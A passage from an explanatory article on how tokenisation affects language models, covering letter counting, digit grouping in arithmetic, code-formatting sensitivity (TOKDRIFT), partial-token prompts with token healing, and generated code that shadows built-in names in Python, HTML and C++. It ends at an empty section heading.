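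For short strings, grouping letters into tokens accounts for about 7 percentage points of Llama's 33.5% error rate, and most of the errors remain when the model receives each letter separately. The true share may be larger, because Llama had no training on separated letters and the unfamiliar input probably caused new errors.

### Reading unfamiliar splits

Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model could still handle text split in ways it had not seen in training. They ran three instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests, on 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept on average.

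| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

When a question is given letter by letter, a model has to work out which words the letters form. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes models' ability to answer such questions to this reconstruction. A model probably could not do this without learning a good deal about spelling. However, counting letters in a normal prompt requires the reverse step, from a token to its letters, and a model may be better in one direction than in the other.

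When a prompt was split into single letters, base models, which have had no instruction tuning, often produced garbled words such as "haviin", although some replies were clearly about the right subject. Zheng and colleagues tested two possible causes with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Both versions could repeat an unusually split word with over 90% accuracy. But when they were given a correctly spelled word in an unusual split and a misspelled word, and had to choose which was misspelled, the base version was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned version 55.8%, close to guessing. The base model apparently treats the prompt as badly spelled text and continues in the same style. Instruction tuning separates the user's text from the reply, so the model can answer a badly spelled question in good English.

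Splitting words into single letters also helped Llama find words for a given acronym (from 49.7% to 57.4%) and choose the right description of a piece of code (from 68.6% to 82.9%). But on CUTE, a benchmark of operations on characters and words, Llama's score fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. CUTE includes tasks on whole words, which may be harder to handle when split into letters.

### Digit grouping in arithmetic

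Arithmetic produced the largest gain. Llama 3.1's tokeniser cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Here the token 991 stands for 9,910, but without the final 3 it would stand for 991. The value of a token therefore depends on how many digits follow it, and the model has to work that out before it can add.

People group digits from the right, as in 8,492,079,913, so that a group's distance from the end always determines its place value. When Zheng and colleagues split numbers this way, without adding the commas, Llama's accuracy on 1,000 additions and subtractions with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The model and the text of the problems had not changed, so in this case the original split caused about half of the errors.

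### How models learn the letters in a token

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small GPT-style models on altered text to find out which patterns in text models learn spelling from. They trained a probe to decide from a token's input embedding whether the token contained a given letter. Guessing would give 50%.

The probe scored 66.7% on normal text. Its score dropped to 53.8% when the researchers replaced every token's spelling with a fixed random string, so that related words such as "dream" and "dreaming" no longer looked alike. Part of the information therefore comes from the link between spelling and meaning.

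The tokeniser itself supplies some of the remaining knowledge of spelling. Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the text at random, which should have left nothing to learn, but the probe still reached 58.2%. With whole words as tokens, it fell to 50.0%. The difference arises because byte-pair encoding's merges affect which tokens can be neighbours. If a tokeniser merges q and u early, for example, a token ending in q will rarely come just before one beginning with u. A model trained to predict the next token can learn such patterns and, with them, some information about the letters at the edges of tokens.

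The probe did worse on longer tokens, scoring 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on tokens of seven or more. This is consistent with GPT-4o's difficulty finding letters inside long tokens.

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, studied when this knowledge appears. They trained models from scratch on an artificial language in which every word was a random string of 4, 6 or 8 letters with its own token, and single letters also had tokens. Of the 19 tasks, 7 involved only whole words, such as reversing the word order of a sentence. The other 12 involved letters, such as deleting every r or spelling each word backwards, but none required counting.

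The models learned the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, their accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer. With 8,192 four-letter words, a model with 45 million parameters began to succeed after 180,000 training steps, and one with 150 million after 81,000. A model with 10 million still had not begun to succeed when training ended at step 750,000.

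Cosma and colleagues explain the delay by what people leave out of their writing. Readers can see how a word is spelled, so writers seldom mention it. The paper expresses this through mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; C) = E[log (p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)))]

Here X is the text around a word and C is the word's spelling. The measure is zero if the two are independent, and the paper puts it at about zero for ordinary text. This can't be literally true, because the surrounding text reveals a lot about which word comes next, and the word determines its spelling. But ordinary text does lack evidence that connects a token's number with its letters, and the argument depends only on that.

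One explanation for the sudden rise in performance uses a theory from *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025). Each time the model learns that a token contains a letter, it forms a link between the two. At first the links form small, separate clusters. Once there are enough links, the clusters quickly merge into one large network, and the model begins to generalise. According to the theory, the number of training steps needed to reach this point should grow in proportion to √(|V| × K), where |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary and K is the number of letters in each.

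Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the delay by √2, or about 1.41. When Cosma and colleagues doubled it from 8,192 to 16,384 words, the delay grew by a factor of 1.44 in the model with 45 million parameters and 1.36 in the one with 150 million. These results agree well with the prediction, but they come from small models and random words. In another test, with Wikipedia sentences and the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the plain model did not learn the letter tasks at all. Commercial models train on far more text and do learn much of this, so the experiment is better evidence that spelling is slow to learn than that it is impossible to learn.

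### Training a model to count letters

Training a model directly on the task can remove most of the errors without changing the tokeniser. Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it was wrong for 15.25% of them. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a different 7,790 words, each labelled with the correct number of r's. The error rate on the original words fell to 0.74%. They repeated the experiment for the letters a and m.

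| Version of GPT-4o | Errors counting r | Errors counting a | Errors counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on r also removed most of the errors for m, even though the examples gave no counts of m. GPT-4o probably had much of the information already and learned to use it through the training. It is unclear why training on r or m did nothing for a, which was initially no harder for GPT-4o than r.

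*StringLLM* (2024) reports large gains from fine-tuning models on a wider range of string tasks. Gemma-2-9b improved from 14.5% to 68.5% on random strings, while its average score on three general benchmarks fell by less than one point. But the models answered by writing programs, which a computer then ran, so the improvement may reflect better code more than better spelling.

Training on one question can also give a misleading impression of progress. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes informal tests from November 2025 in which the leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly but failed on slight variations. Gemini gave a wrong answer when "strawberry" had an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents screenshots as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. These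 are only a few selected failures, but they are consistent with the models having memorised the answer.

### Counting characters inside a model

Models can also learn to count characters without special training if counting helps them predict ordinary text. In October 2025 Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. To put a line break in the right place, the model has to use tokens of varying length to estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers found that the model represents the running character count in its hidden states as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Other parts of the network compare that position with the line width.

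Text with fixed line widths is common in training data, and a good estimate of length helps the model predict every line break in it. A correct count of the r's in a word helps with few passages. Line breaks also depend only on the total number of characters, so the model can predict them without information about which letters they are.

*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* found internal counts of repeated items as well. The researchers copied hidden states from one prompt into another to see how the answer changed. Individual tokens carried information about how many items had appeared so far, and this information transferred to the new context. Smaller counts appeared in the lower layers.

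### Models that read letters or bytes

Cosma and colleagues added a small network, with about 1 million parameters, that reads the characters in each token. The main model can use this network's output while still reading and writing ordinary tokens. With the addition, the model with 10 million parameters began to succeed at letter tasks after 77,000 steps, slightly sooner than the plain model with 150 million. They describe the point at which success begins as effectively independent of vocabulary size. Doubling the vocabulary made no difference to it in the middle-sized model, but delayed it from 77,000 to 110,000 steps in the smallest.

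A more radical solution is to remove the tokeniser and train the model on bytes, as in *Bolmo* (2025). The model then no longer has to learn which letters a token contains. The main drawback is the extra computation. In an example from Conde and colleagues, a short answer takes 6 predictions with GPT-4o's tokens and would take 25 with letters. A transformer's attention compares each position with earlier ones, so its computation grows roughly with the square of the length, and four times as many positions mean about 16 times as many comparisons. Choosing among a few hundred bytes is simpler than choosing among 200,000 tokens, which offsets part of the increase. According to Cosma and colleagues, models trained on characters or bytes also learn more slowly and need more data.

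Reading bytes instead of tokens would not make counting trivial. When each letter was its own token but GPT-4o mini wrote out no steps, it counted the b's correctly in only 12.6% of the longest strings. Llama still miscounted about a quarter of short strings when it received them letter by letter. Both models had trained on ordinary tokens, so a model trained on bytes from the start might do considerably better. But a transformer trained on bytes would still have a fixed number of layers, and it would probably still need to write down a running count for long strings.

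## Spaces and letter case that change a model's answer about code

Unlike questions about the letters in a word, most questions about code don't depend on information that tokens partly hide. A space before a bracket rarely matters to a programmer who wants a bug fixed, and in most places the compiler ignores it. But an extra space changes the tokens that a model receives. In *TOKDRIFT*, published in October 2025, Li and colleagues tested whether it also changes the model's answer.

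### The 24 rewrites in TOKDRIFT

Li and colleagues wrote 24 rules for semantics-preserving rewrites, which change a program's text without changing what it does. Eighteen rules add spaces next to operators, brackets and other punctuation. The other six convert names between the usual Java style for variables (`sortedLst`) and the usual Python style (`sorted_lst`), or put the whole name in capitals.

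| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Java name to underscores | `sortedLst` | `sorted_lst` |
| Python name to capitals | `triangle_area` | `TRIANGLE_AREA` |
| Space inside empty parentheses | `alpha()` | `alpha( )` |
| Space after a dot | `.factorial` | `. factorial` |
| Space after every operator (the broadest rule) | `(l: list):` | `( l: list) :` |

The researchers applied one rule at a time, everywhere it fit in the program. The renaming rules keep the words in a name, unlike renaming that misleads the reader, although writing a name in capitals may suggest that a variable is a constant.

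The nine models were small, medium and large versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. Eight benchmarks supplied 1,546 programs in Java and Python. The models had to fix bugs in some programs, translate others into the other language, and describe the rest in words and then write them again from their own descriptions. Every task ended in code that the researchers could run against tests. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain a different result after a rewrite.

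One translation task involved the call `.factorial`, whose tokens change when a space follows the dot. Without the space, the model named a function `comb` but later referred to it as `combin`, so the program failed. With the unusual space, the translation was correct.

### Flips that the average hides

Most rules hardly affect average accuracy. Averaged over the nine models, the effects range from a loss of 2.90 percentage points to a gain of 0.32. The largest drop for a single model came from the broadest spacing rule, which lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy on Java input from 43.15% to 34.88%, or 64 fewer correct answers out of 774. The same rule caused a net loss of one correct answer for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

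Average accuracy can change little even when many individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 60 of a benchmark's 100 programs right, and a rule then rewrites 50 of the programs. After the rewrite, the model gets five of those 60 wrong but corrects five of its earlier mistakes. Accuracy is still 60%, but the result has changed for 10 of the 50 rewritten programs.

Li and colleagues call this share the model's sensitivity, which is 20% in the example. In symbols:

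Sensitivity = (1 / |X′|) × Σ |Y_after(x) − Y_before(x)|

Here X′ is the set of inputs that the rule altered, and Y is 1 if the model's code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the inputs x in X′. Leaving out unaltered inputs matters because their results cannot change under greedy decoding, so including them would dilute the figure.

Average sensitivity was 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate of the nine models, flipped on 6.09% of altered inputs, or about 916 out of 15,042. Its highest sensitivity to a single rule was 60%, which may come from a small group of programs, since a model that flipped on three of five altered programs would also score 60%.

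*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), which tests two models on descriptions of computer hardware, gives an example of a rising average that hides losses. When the researchers renamed the identifiers, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy rose by 9.8 points, but the model failed on 19.5% of the behaviours it had previously got right. The second figure counts only losses, whereas sensitivity counts flips in both directions.

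### Model size and hidden states

Larger models were usually less sensitive to spacing, but not to naming style. The table shows the percentage of altered inputs that flipped.

| Model family | Naming, small | Naming, medium | Naming, large | Spacing, small | Spacing, medium | Spacing, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 11.48 | 10.68 | 9.43 | 10.22 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.73 | 7.95 | 8.27 | 7.07 | 8.87 | 5.71 |
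| DeepSeek-Coder | 9.88 | 8.95 | 8.95 | 8.36 | 8.71 | 6.26 |

The differences between model sizes were statistically significant for spacing, except between the small and medium models of Qwen and DeepSeek. They were not significant for naming. Sensitivity also depends on how many tasks are borderline for a model. A model that fails every task both before and after a rewrite has a sensitivity of zero, so a small model with low sensitivity is not necessarily robust.

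Li and colleagues then compared hidden states in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. For each place where a rule changed the tokens, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden states before and after the rewrite. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers, and fell again at the output. For two rules, it stayed low in the middle layers. One put a space inside empty parentheses and was among the rules that caused the most flips. The other put a space between a closing parenthesis and a dot.

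The researchers conclude that the problem originates in the early embeddings. But low similarity at the input is expected, because different tokens have different rows in the input embedding table. The rise in similarity in the middle layers suggests that the model recovers much of the shared meaning. These measurements don't show that the remaining difference caused any particular change in the answer. To test that, the researchers would have to replace the altered hidden states with the original ones and see whether the original answer came back.

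### Separating the tokens from the edit

Any small edit to a prompt might flip some answers, even one that has little to do with how names are split into tokens. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.41 and another 0.40 (invented figures). Greedy decoding picks the first. An edit anywhere in the prompt could shift these values enough that it picks the second instead, and the model would then continue the program from that token. TOKDRIFT has no comparison group of arbitrary edits, such as an extra word in a comment, so it cannot show how many of its flips come from this general instability.

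Its best evidence for a token effect is that altered programs flipped more often when the rewrite changed how at least one name was split into tokens. Llama 3's tokeniser, for example, splits `sortedLst` into "sorted", "L" and "st", but `sorted_lst` into "sorted" and "_lst". For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the flip rates were 10.57% with such a change and 6.58% without one under the naming rules, and 7.37% and 5.09% under the spacing rules.

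However, the two groups may differ in other ways. A long program with many names is more likely to contain one that splits differently, and it also gives the rule more places to apply and the model more chances to make a mistake. By the paper's counts, about two thirds of this model's flips under the spacing rules occurred in programs where every name was split as before, although the tokens around the punctuation had changed.

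Li and colleagues also suggest that models do worse on forms they have rarely seen. In Java code on GitHub, `()` appears about 144 million times and `( )` only 195,000 times. This would make the errors a matter of habits learned in training as much as of token boundaries, since a rare string of characters is also a rare string of tokens. Rarity does not predict the flips very well, though. A space between a dot and a name is among the most disruptive changes, but in Python this form is 38% as common as the usual one. (That count may be too high, because sentences in comments also have a space after a full stop.)

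The hardware study also leaves the question open. Its most disruptive rewrite only added redundant parentheses, yet Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost 21.8% of the behaviours it had previously got right, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite lost 27.0%. The paper lists tokenisation, learned code style, the prompt and quantisation (storing a model's values at lower precision) as possible causes, but its experiment cannot separate their effects.

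A cleaner test changes the tokens without changing any characters, as in the earlier experiments with single-letter splits. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) applied this method to HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. They split each prompt at random into other tokens from the same vocabulary and gave it to OLMo-2 7B Instruct, an open model, with greedy decoding. Some new splits led to correct programs for problems that the model otherwise missed, while others hurt results on easy problems, so token boundaries alone can change whether the model's program is correct.

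Jain and colleagues also tried typos, which change both the text and its tokens. The model solved more problems with typos than with random splits. The researchers infer that much of the variety in the answers to misspelled prompts comes from the changed text itself. The result is also consistent with random splits disturbing the prompt more, since they can break up many words that a typo leaves whole. The two kinds of change had similar effects on the hidden states. During training, the average displacement they caused settled in every layer except the last, where it grew. Differences at the output, like those in TOKDRIFT's layer analysis, are therefore not specific to tokenisation.

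A third approach is to train models without tokens. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, trained models of the same design on source code, some on tokens and some on raw bytes. They trained others on a mixture of 90% compressed text, such as tokens, and 10% bytes, then gave these models only bytes to read. They report that the mixed models kept most of the robustness of the pure byte models. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained on tokens and bytes solved 30.5% of HumanEval-Plus problems, compared with 29.3% for the token model and 24.4% for the byte model. If reading bytes makes a model more robust, the tokeniser must contribute to the fragility. But neither this result nor the one from Jain and colleagues shows what share of TOKDRIFT's flips the tokens caused.

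### Edits that change only the token

Different tokens for the same word, such as "February" with and without a leading space, can also cause problems when a model writes. In *Say Anything but This* (January 2026), Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee tested whether models treat such pairs as the same word. They bracketed 5% of the words in news articles, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and told eleven open models to replace only the bracketed words.

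The researchers sorted more than 11,000 attempts into three groups. In the first, the model replaced the word, for example "get" with "receive". In the second, it repeated the word with the same tokens. In the third, the tokens were different but spelled the same word, so a reader would see no change. Ayoobi and colleagues call these phantom edits and describe eight types, including several that involve whitespace:

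- The model swaps a token that includes a leading space for the same word without one.
- It splits the space off as a separate token, as when " Guy" becomes a space followed by "Guy", or pairs a separate space with a word token that already has one.
- It replaces the leading space with a line break followed by the word.

In Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token, which the paper attributes mainly to pairs of tokens with and without a space. Only 2.3% reduced the number of tokens. Larger models did not consistently make fewer phantom edits.

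The paper's interpretation is that the models mistake a new token for a new word. A simpler explanation is that they copied the word instead of replacing it. The tokens around a word affect how the tokeniser splits it, and "February" has no space before it when it directly follows an opening bracket. A model that copies the word but drops or moves the bracket can therefore change the token without treating it as a replacement.

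The researchers also blocked the output tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. The share of phantom edits then fell to between 0% and about 5%, and most models left fewer words unchanged. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could already do the task. But blocking a word's tokens makes the word harder to copy, whatever the reason for copying it. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so some failures may be due to chance, and they tested news text, not code. A similar failure in code would be a model reporting that it renamed a variable when the name is still the same.

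### Prompts that end inside a token

Token boundaries have their clearest effect in code completion, where a model continues a line that a programmer has started. Suppose the programmer has typed `def main()` and the next character should be a colon. Many tokenisers have a single token for `():`, so in the training data the complete line nearly always ends in that token. The unfinished line ends in a different token, `()`, which was almost never followed by a colon in training. The model has therefore learned not to predict a colon after `()`, and it writes something else.

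This is the prompt-boundary problem, which *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the partial token problem. In an English example from the paper, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gives the letter g a probability of only 0.002 after "natural language processin". The model has learned " processing" as one token, so g is very unlikely after the tokens " process" and "in". The complete phrase is about 30 million times more probable in its usual tokens than with the g added separately.

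An English prompt that ends with a whole word and no trailing space rarely stops partway through a token, because tokens rarely continue across a space. In code, tokenisers merge long runs of punctuation, so a prompt that ends just after a punctuation mark can stop partway through a token. Xu and colleagues found that in Python, 68% of the positions just after a punctuation mark were inside a token with the Llama 3 or Qwen 3 tokeniser, and 25% with Gemma's.

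To measure the effect, the researchers gave models a complete piece of code and asked them to repeat it, with the first part of the repetition already written. That part ended either inside a token or at the token boundary just before it. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 88.48% of cases from the token boundary but in only 5.05% from inside a token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 99.23% and 5.20%. In one failure, Qwen3-32B continued `def reverse_words(` by immediately closing the parenthesis, leaving out the argument `s`, even though the full line appeared earlier in the prompt. The researchers tested only positions where the problem could occur, so these figures are not error rates for code completion in general.

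Larger models did no better. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models have learned more thoroughly how the tokeniser usually splits text and assign a lower probability to the missing character. Unlike the flips in TOKDRIFT, these errors have a clear cause, because moving the end of the prompt back to a token boundary removes most of them.

The usual repair is token healing, which works in four steps for the line above:

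1. The software tokenises `def main()` and finds that the last token is `()`.
2. It removes that token, leaving `def main`.
3. It lets the model choose the next token, but only from tokens that begin with `()`.
4. The model can now pick `():`, and generation continues as normal.

JetBrains built token healing into the code completion in its programming tools, according to *Full Line Code Completion* (2024). The model has long tokens, which help it suggest whole lines but make the cursor more likely to fall inside one. In the paper's example, the programmer has typed `for i` and wants `for i in range`. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) reports that models with one tokeniser could hardly write valid code for the HumanEval benchmark without token healing, probably because its prompts ended inside a token.

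Token healing, which goes back one token before generating, sometimes does not go back far enough. GPT-2 continues "Hello, worl" as "Hello, worlwide", and *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) shows that token healing does not help, because the last token is "l" and the most probable token beginning with "l" is "l" again. Token healing also has no effect when the last token is not the start of any longer token, as with "delim" in *Empowering Character-level Text Infilling by Eliminating Sub-Tokens* (2024).

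Other methods go back further in the prompt. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that returns to the last complete tokens and forces the model's output to match the characters already typed, which also handles trailing spaces and half-finished indentation. ByteSampler, an exact method, considers every valid series of tokens that could cover the prompt. In tests by Xu and colleagues, token healing raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on code from 5.05% to 94.09%. ByteSampler raised it to 100% but needed about one extra run of the model per completion. DeepSeek instead randomly split some of the tokens that combine punctuation marks when training DeepSeek-V3, but it did not publish a test of how much this helped.

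Chat programs mostly avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. It can return in systems that keep adding text to a running record, such as those where a model uses tools to work through a long task. In an example from *TokTier* (2026), one piece of text ends in "pipe" and the next begins with "line". If the software tokenises the pieces separately, Llama-3.1-8B receives two tokens instead of the single token for " pipeline". Tokenising the text around the join again fixes this.

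### Evidence on frontier models

TOKDRIFT and the prompt-boundary tests used open-weight models, and there is less evidence on the strongest closed models. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to fill in missing code in four programming languages. When they removed all the optional spaces, indentation and line breaks, average accuracy hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3's went from 79.1% to 80.0%. Removing only one of these elements lowered Gemini's accuracy significantly but changed Claude's by less than 1.6%. Because these are averages, many answers could have changed from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right, without affecting them.

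*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests newer models on questions about what a program does when it runs. GPT-5.2 answered 99.12% of the original questions correctly, but perturbed versions changed its score by −19.52 on the paper's robustness measure, compared with +0.25 for Gemini 3 Pro. High accuracy on ordinary programs therefore does not guarantee stability. The paper covers changes to inputs and code in general, so its figures do not measure sensitivity to spaces or letter case.

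The best evidence that tokenisation affects a frontier model's accuracy comes from arithmetic. GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, and *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that the model calculates more accurately when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three. A general weakness with long numbers wouldn't explain this pattern, because it would make accuracy fall steadily with length.

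None of these studies reports a flip rate for a closed frontier model when only spacing or letter case changes. Researchers could measure one through a standard API, since TOKDRIFT's rules change only the text of the prompt. They could use harmless edits to comments as a control. Changing the tokens while keeping the text the same is harder, because it requires feeding tokens to the model directly, which companies rarely let outsiders do.

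## Generated code that overwrites built-in functions

Models make mistakes with names even in ordinary code with conventional spacing, such as giving a variable the name of a built-in function that the program still has to call. Python's scope rules allow this, so the assignment raises no error, and whether it causes harm depends on the rest of the program.

### Collisions in Python

Suppose a user asks for a function that scales a list of numbers so that the largest becomes 1. A model might write this:

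```python
def scale(values):
    max = max(values)    # UnboundLocalError
    return [v / max for v in values]
```

The second line looks natural, but the assignment makes `max` a local name that has no value yet, so every call fails. The same error occurred with `len` in the earlier `report` function. Renaming the variable to `largest` fixes the problem.

At the top level of a file, the same kind of line works the first time.

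```python
max = max([3, 9, 4])    # 9
max([2, 7])             # TypeError: 'int' object is not callable
```

The first line calls the built-in function and stores the result, 9, under the function's name, so the second line tries to call a number. A script that computes only one maximum doesn't trigger this error.

The error can also appear when nobody has changed the code. Data analysts often work in notebooks, where they run small blocks of code one at a time and names keep their values between runs. A block containing `max = max(values)` works once and fails when the analyst runs it again.

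Function parameters can hide built-ins too. An assignment such as `list = [3, 1, 2]` breaks a later call to `list(...)`, and a parameter called `list` does the same inside its function:

```python
def unique(list):
    return list(set(list))    # TypeError: 'list' object is not callable
```

Here `set(list)` removes the duplicates, and the outer `list` call should turn the result back into a list. But inside the function, `list` refers to the argument, which Python cannot call.

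These programs stop with an error message, but others keep running and give wrong results. The Open Source Security Foundation's guideline *Avoid reusing names of variables, functions, classes, built-in functions, packages* contains a program that defines its own `len`, which adds up the numbers in a list instead of counting them. For the numbers 1 to 9, `len` gives 9 before the definition and 45 after it. The new version fails on text because it tries to add a letter to a number.

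The guideline also shows a class called `os` that replaces Python's standard `os` module. `os.getpid()` then returns "Not implemented" instead of the process ID. People wrote both programs as demonstrations, so they are not evidence of how often models make this mistake.

### Collisions in web pages and C++

In a web page, a name clash can leave a button that does nothing.

```html
<textarea id="notes"></textarea>
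<button onclick="clear()">Clear</button>
<script>
  function clear() {
    document.getElementById("notes").value = "";
  }
</script>
```

The function `clear` is correct and works when other code in the script calls it. But when code in a button's `onclick` attribute calls `clear`, the browser looks for that name first on the button, then on any form around it, then on the `document` object that represents the page, and only then among the page's global functions. The `document` object has an old method called `clear`, which browsers keep so that old pages don't break. The click runs that method, which does nothing, and the browser reports no error.

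Under the same rule, a button with `onclick="open()"` calls `document.open()`, which erases the page. Renaming the function, for example to `clearNotes`, avoids the problem. So does attaching it from the script with `addEventListener`, because the browser then looks up the name in the script's own scope.

C++ has a clash that can catch programs dealing with coordinates.

```cpp
#include <cmath>

double x1 = 0;
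double y1 = 0;    // error on many systems

int main() {}
```

On Linux and similar systems, the mathematics library includes a function called `y1`, which computes a Bessel function, used to describe things such as the vibrations of a drum. C++ does not allow a function and a variable to share a name in the same scope, so the compiler rejects a program that declares a global variable named `y1`. The variable `x1` causes no trouble, and `y1` would be fine if it were declared inside `main`.

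The C++ standard does not require the Bessel function `y1`, so the same file may compile on one system and fail on another. A model can easily miss the name clash, since `x1` and `y1` are the usual names for a point's coordinates and few programs use Bessel functions. This error is the least dangerous of the group because the program can't run until someone fixes it.

### Why models write such code

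Each line of these programs is plausible by itself. Beginners often find the largest number in a list by setting `max = 0` and raising it whenever they meet a larger value. This does no harm because their program never calls the built-in `max`. Other working code often stores a database record's number in a variable called `id`, and functions in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, have parameters called `input`. Training on this code makes a model more likely to use these names, and because the programs work, nothing in them shows that the names are risky.

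Patterns from other languages may contribute to this error. In Java, `int max = Math.max(a, b);` is correct because the function belongs to `Math`, so the variable can't hide it. The same pattern in Python, `max = max(a, b)`, fails inside a function.

No experiment seems to have tested this explanation for `max`, but there is evidence of similar confusion between languages. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder 2,268 programming problems in Python and Java. They looked for problems that a model solved in only one language, and checked whether it had used a function that behaves differently in the two languages.

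One problem was to count the sentences that begin with "I". In Java, `split` accepts a regular expression, so one call can split text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. The model's Python version passed a similar expression to Python's `split`, which treats it as literal text and finds no match. The researchers attribute such mistakes to models' reliance on frequent patterns in their training data.

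For a clash to cause an error, a program must hide a built-in and then call it. The probability of both is:

P(clash) = P(hide) × P(call | hide)

Suppose a model names a variable `list` in 5% of programs and normally calls the function `list` later in 20% (both figures are invented). If the variable did not affect the later call, 1% of programs would contain a clash. But the model can use the earlier assignment when it writes the later line. If this lowered the chance of a call to 1% in programs with that variable, only 0.05% of all programs would contain a clash.

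The line `max = max(values)` may be an exception. Programmers often name a variable after the function that produces its value, as in `max_value = max(values)`. A call to `max` is therefore a likely continuation of `max =`, so the assignment may make the error more likely.

Tokenisation is an unlikely cause of these errors. Names such as `max` and `list` are short and common, and a tokeniser usually has a single token for each. A model that could not recognise two uses of the same short name would rarely write a working program.

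### What linters count

Pylint's warning W0622 covers redefined built-ins. It is based only on the name, not on whether the program later calls the function, so it applies to harmless cases as well as harmful ones. A team that wants to use `id` as a variable can add it to a list of permitted names, but Pylint ignores that list for names at the top level of a file and for names that a function declares global.

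A similar warning, W0621, covers functions that reuse a name from an outer scope. It is easy to confuse with W0622, but it usually doesn't involve built-ins.

```python
def longest(words):
    return max(words, key=len)

words = ["fig", "banana"]
print(longest(words))
```

This program correctly prints "banana", but Pylint reports W0621 because the parameter `words` has the same name as the global variable below it.

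The outer-name warning was already more common than the built-in warning before language models wrote much code. *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects* (2021) reports 2,548 outer-name warnings and 536 redefined built-ins. Programmers therefore redefined built-ins regularly, and models learn from code like theirs.

Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the giant*, ran Pylint on 2,792 Python programs that ChatGPT had written with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The programs answered problems from LeetCode, a website for programming interview practice. The warning for redefined outer names (W0621) was about ten times as common as any of the other 12 types, which included the warning for redefined built-ins (W0622). Redefined built-ins were therefore at most about a tenth as common as redefined outer names, compared with about a fifth in the machine-learning projects.

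This does not show that ChatGPT was more careful than people with built-in names, because the high number of W0621 warnings may come from the task. In their printed example prompt, Arefin and colleagues ask ChatGPT to include code that runs the solution. Such code often stores its test data under the same name as the function's parameter, like `words` in the example above. Arefin and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT has a general problem with defining variables consistently, but a program can have many W0621 warnings and no errors.

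In *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, Chen, Su and Cummings (2025) found the same pattern with newer models. They asked six models (Mistral 7B, Gemini, DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Copilot and Grok 3) to write programs that find a route around obstacles. Each model wrote two programs for each of three algorithms, one to find any path and one to find the shortest path, for a total of 36 programs.

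Redefined outer names were among the most common issues for every model except Gemini, whose programs all scored zero for style, mainly because of bad indentation. The full lists of warnings for the 36 programs contain about 300 redefined outer names, roughly eight per program, and no redefined built-ins. The sample is too small to rule out a low rate of redefined built-ins. If 2% of programs by such models redefined one, 36 programs would still contain none almost half the time.

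The style scores were also a poor guide to whether the programs worked. All six models failed to implement one of the algorithms, which plans a path along a Voronoi diagram to stay far from obstacles, but several of the failed programs still had above-average Pylint scores.

### Errors when the programs run

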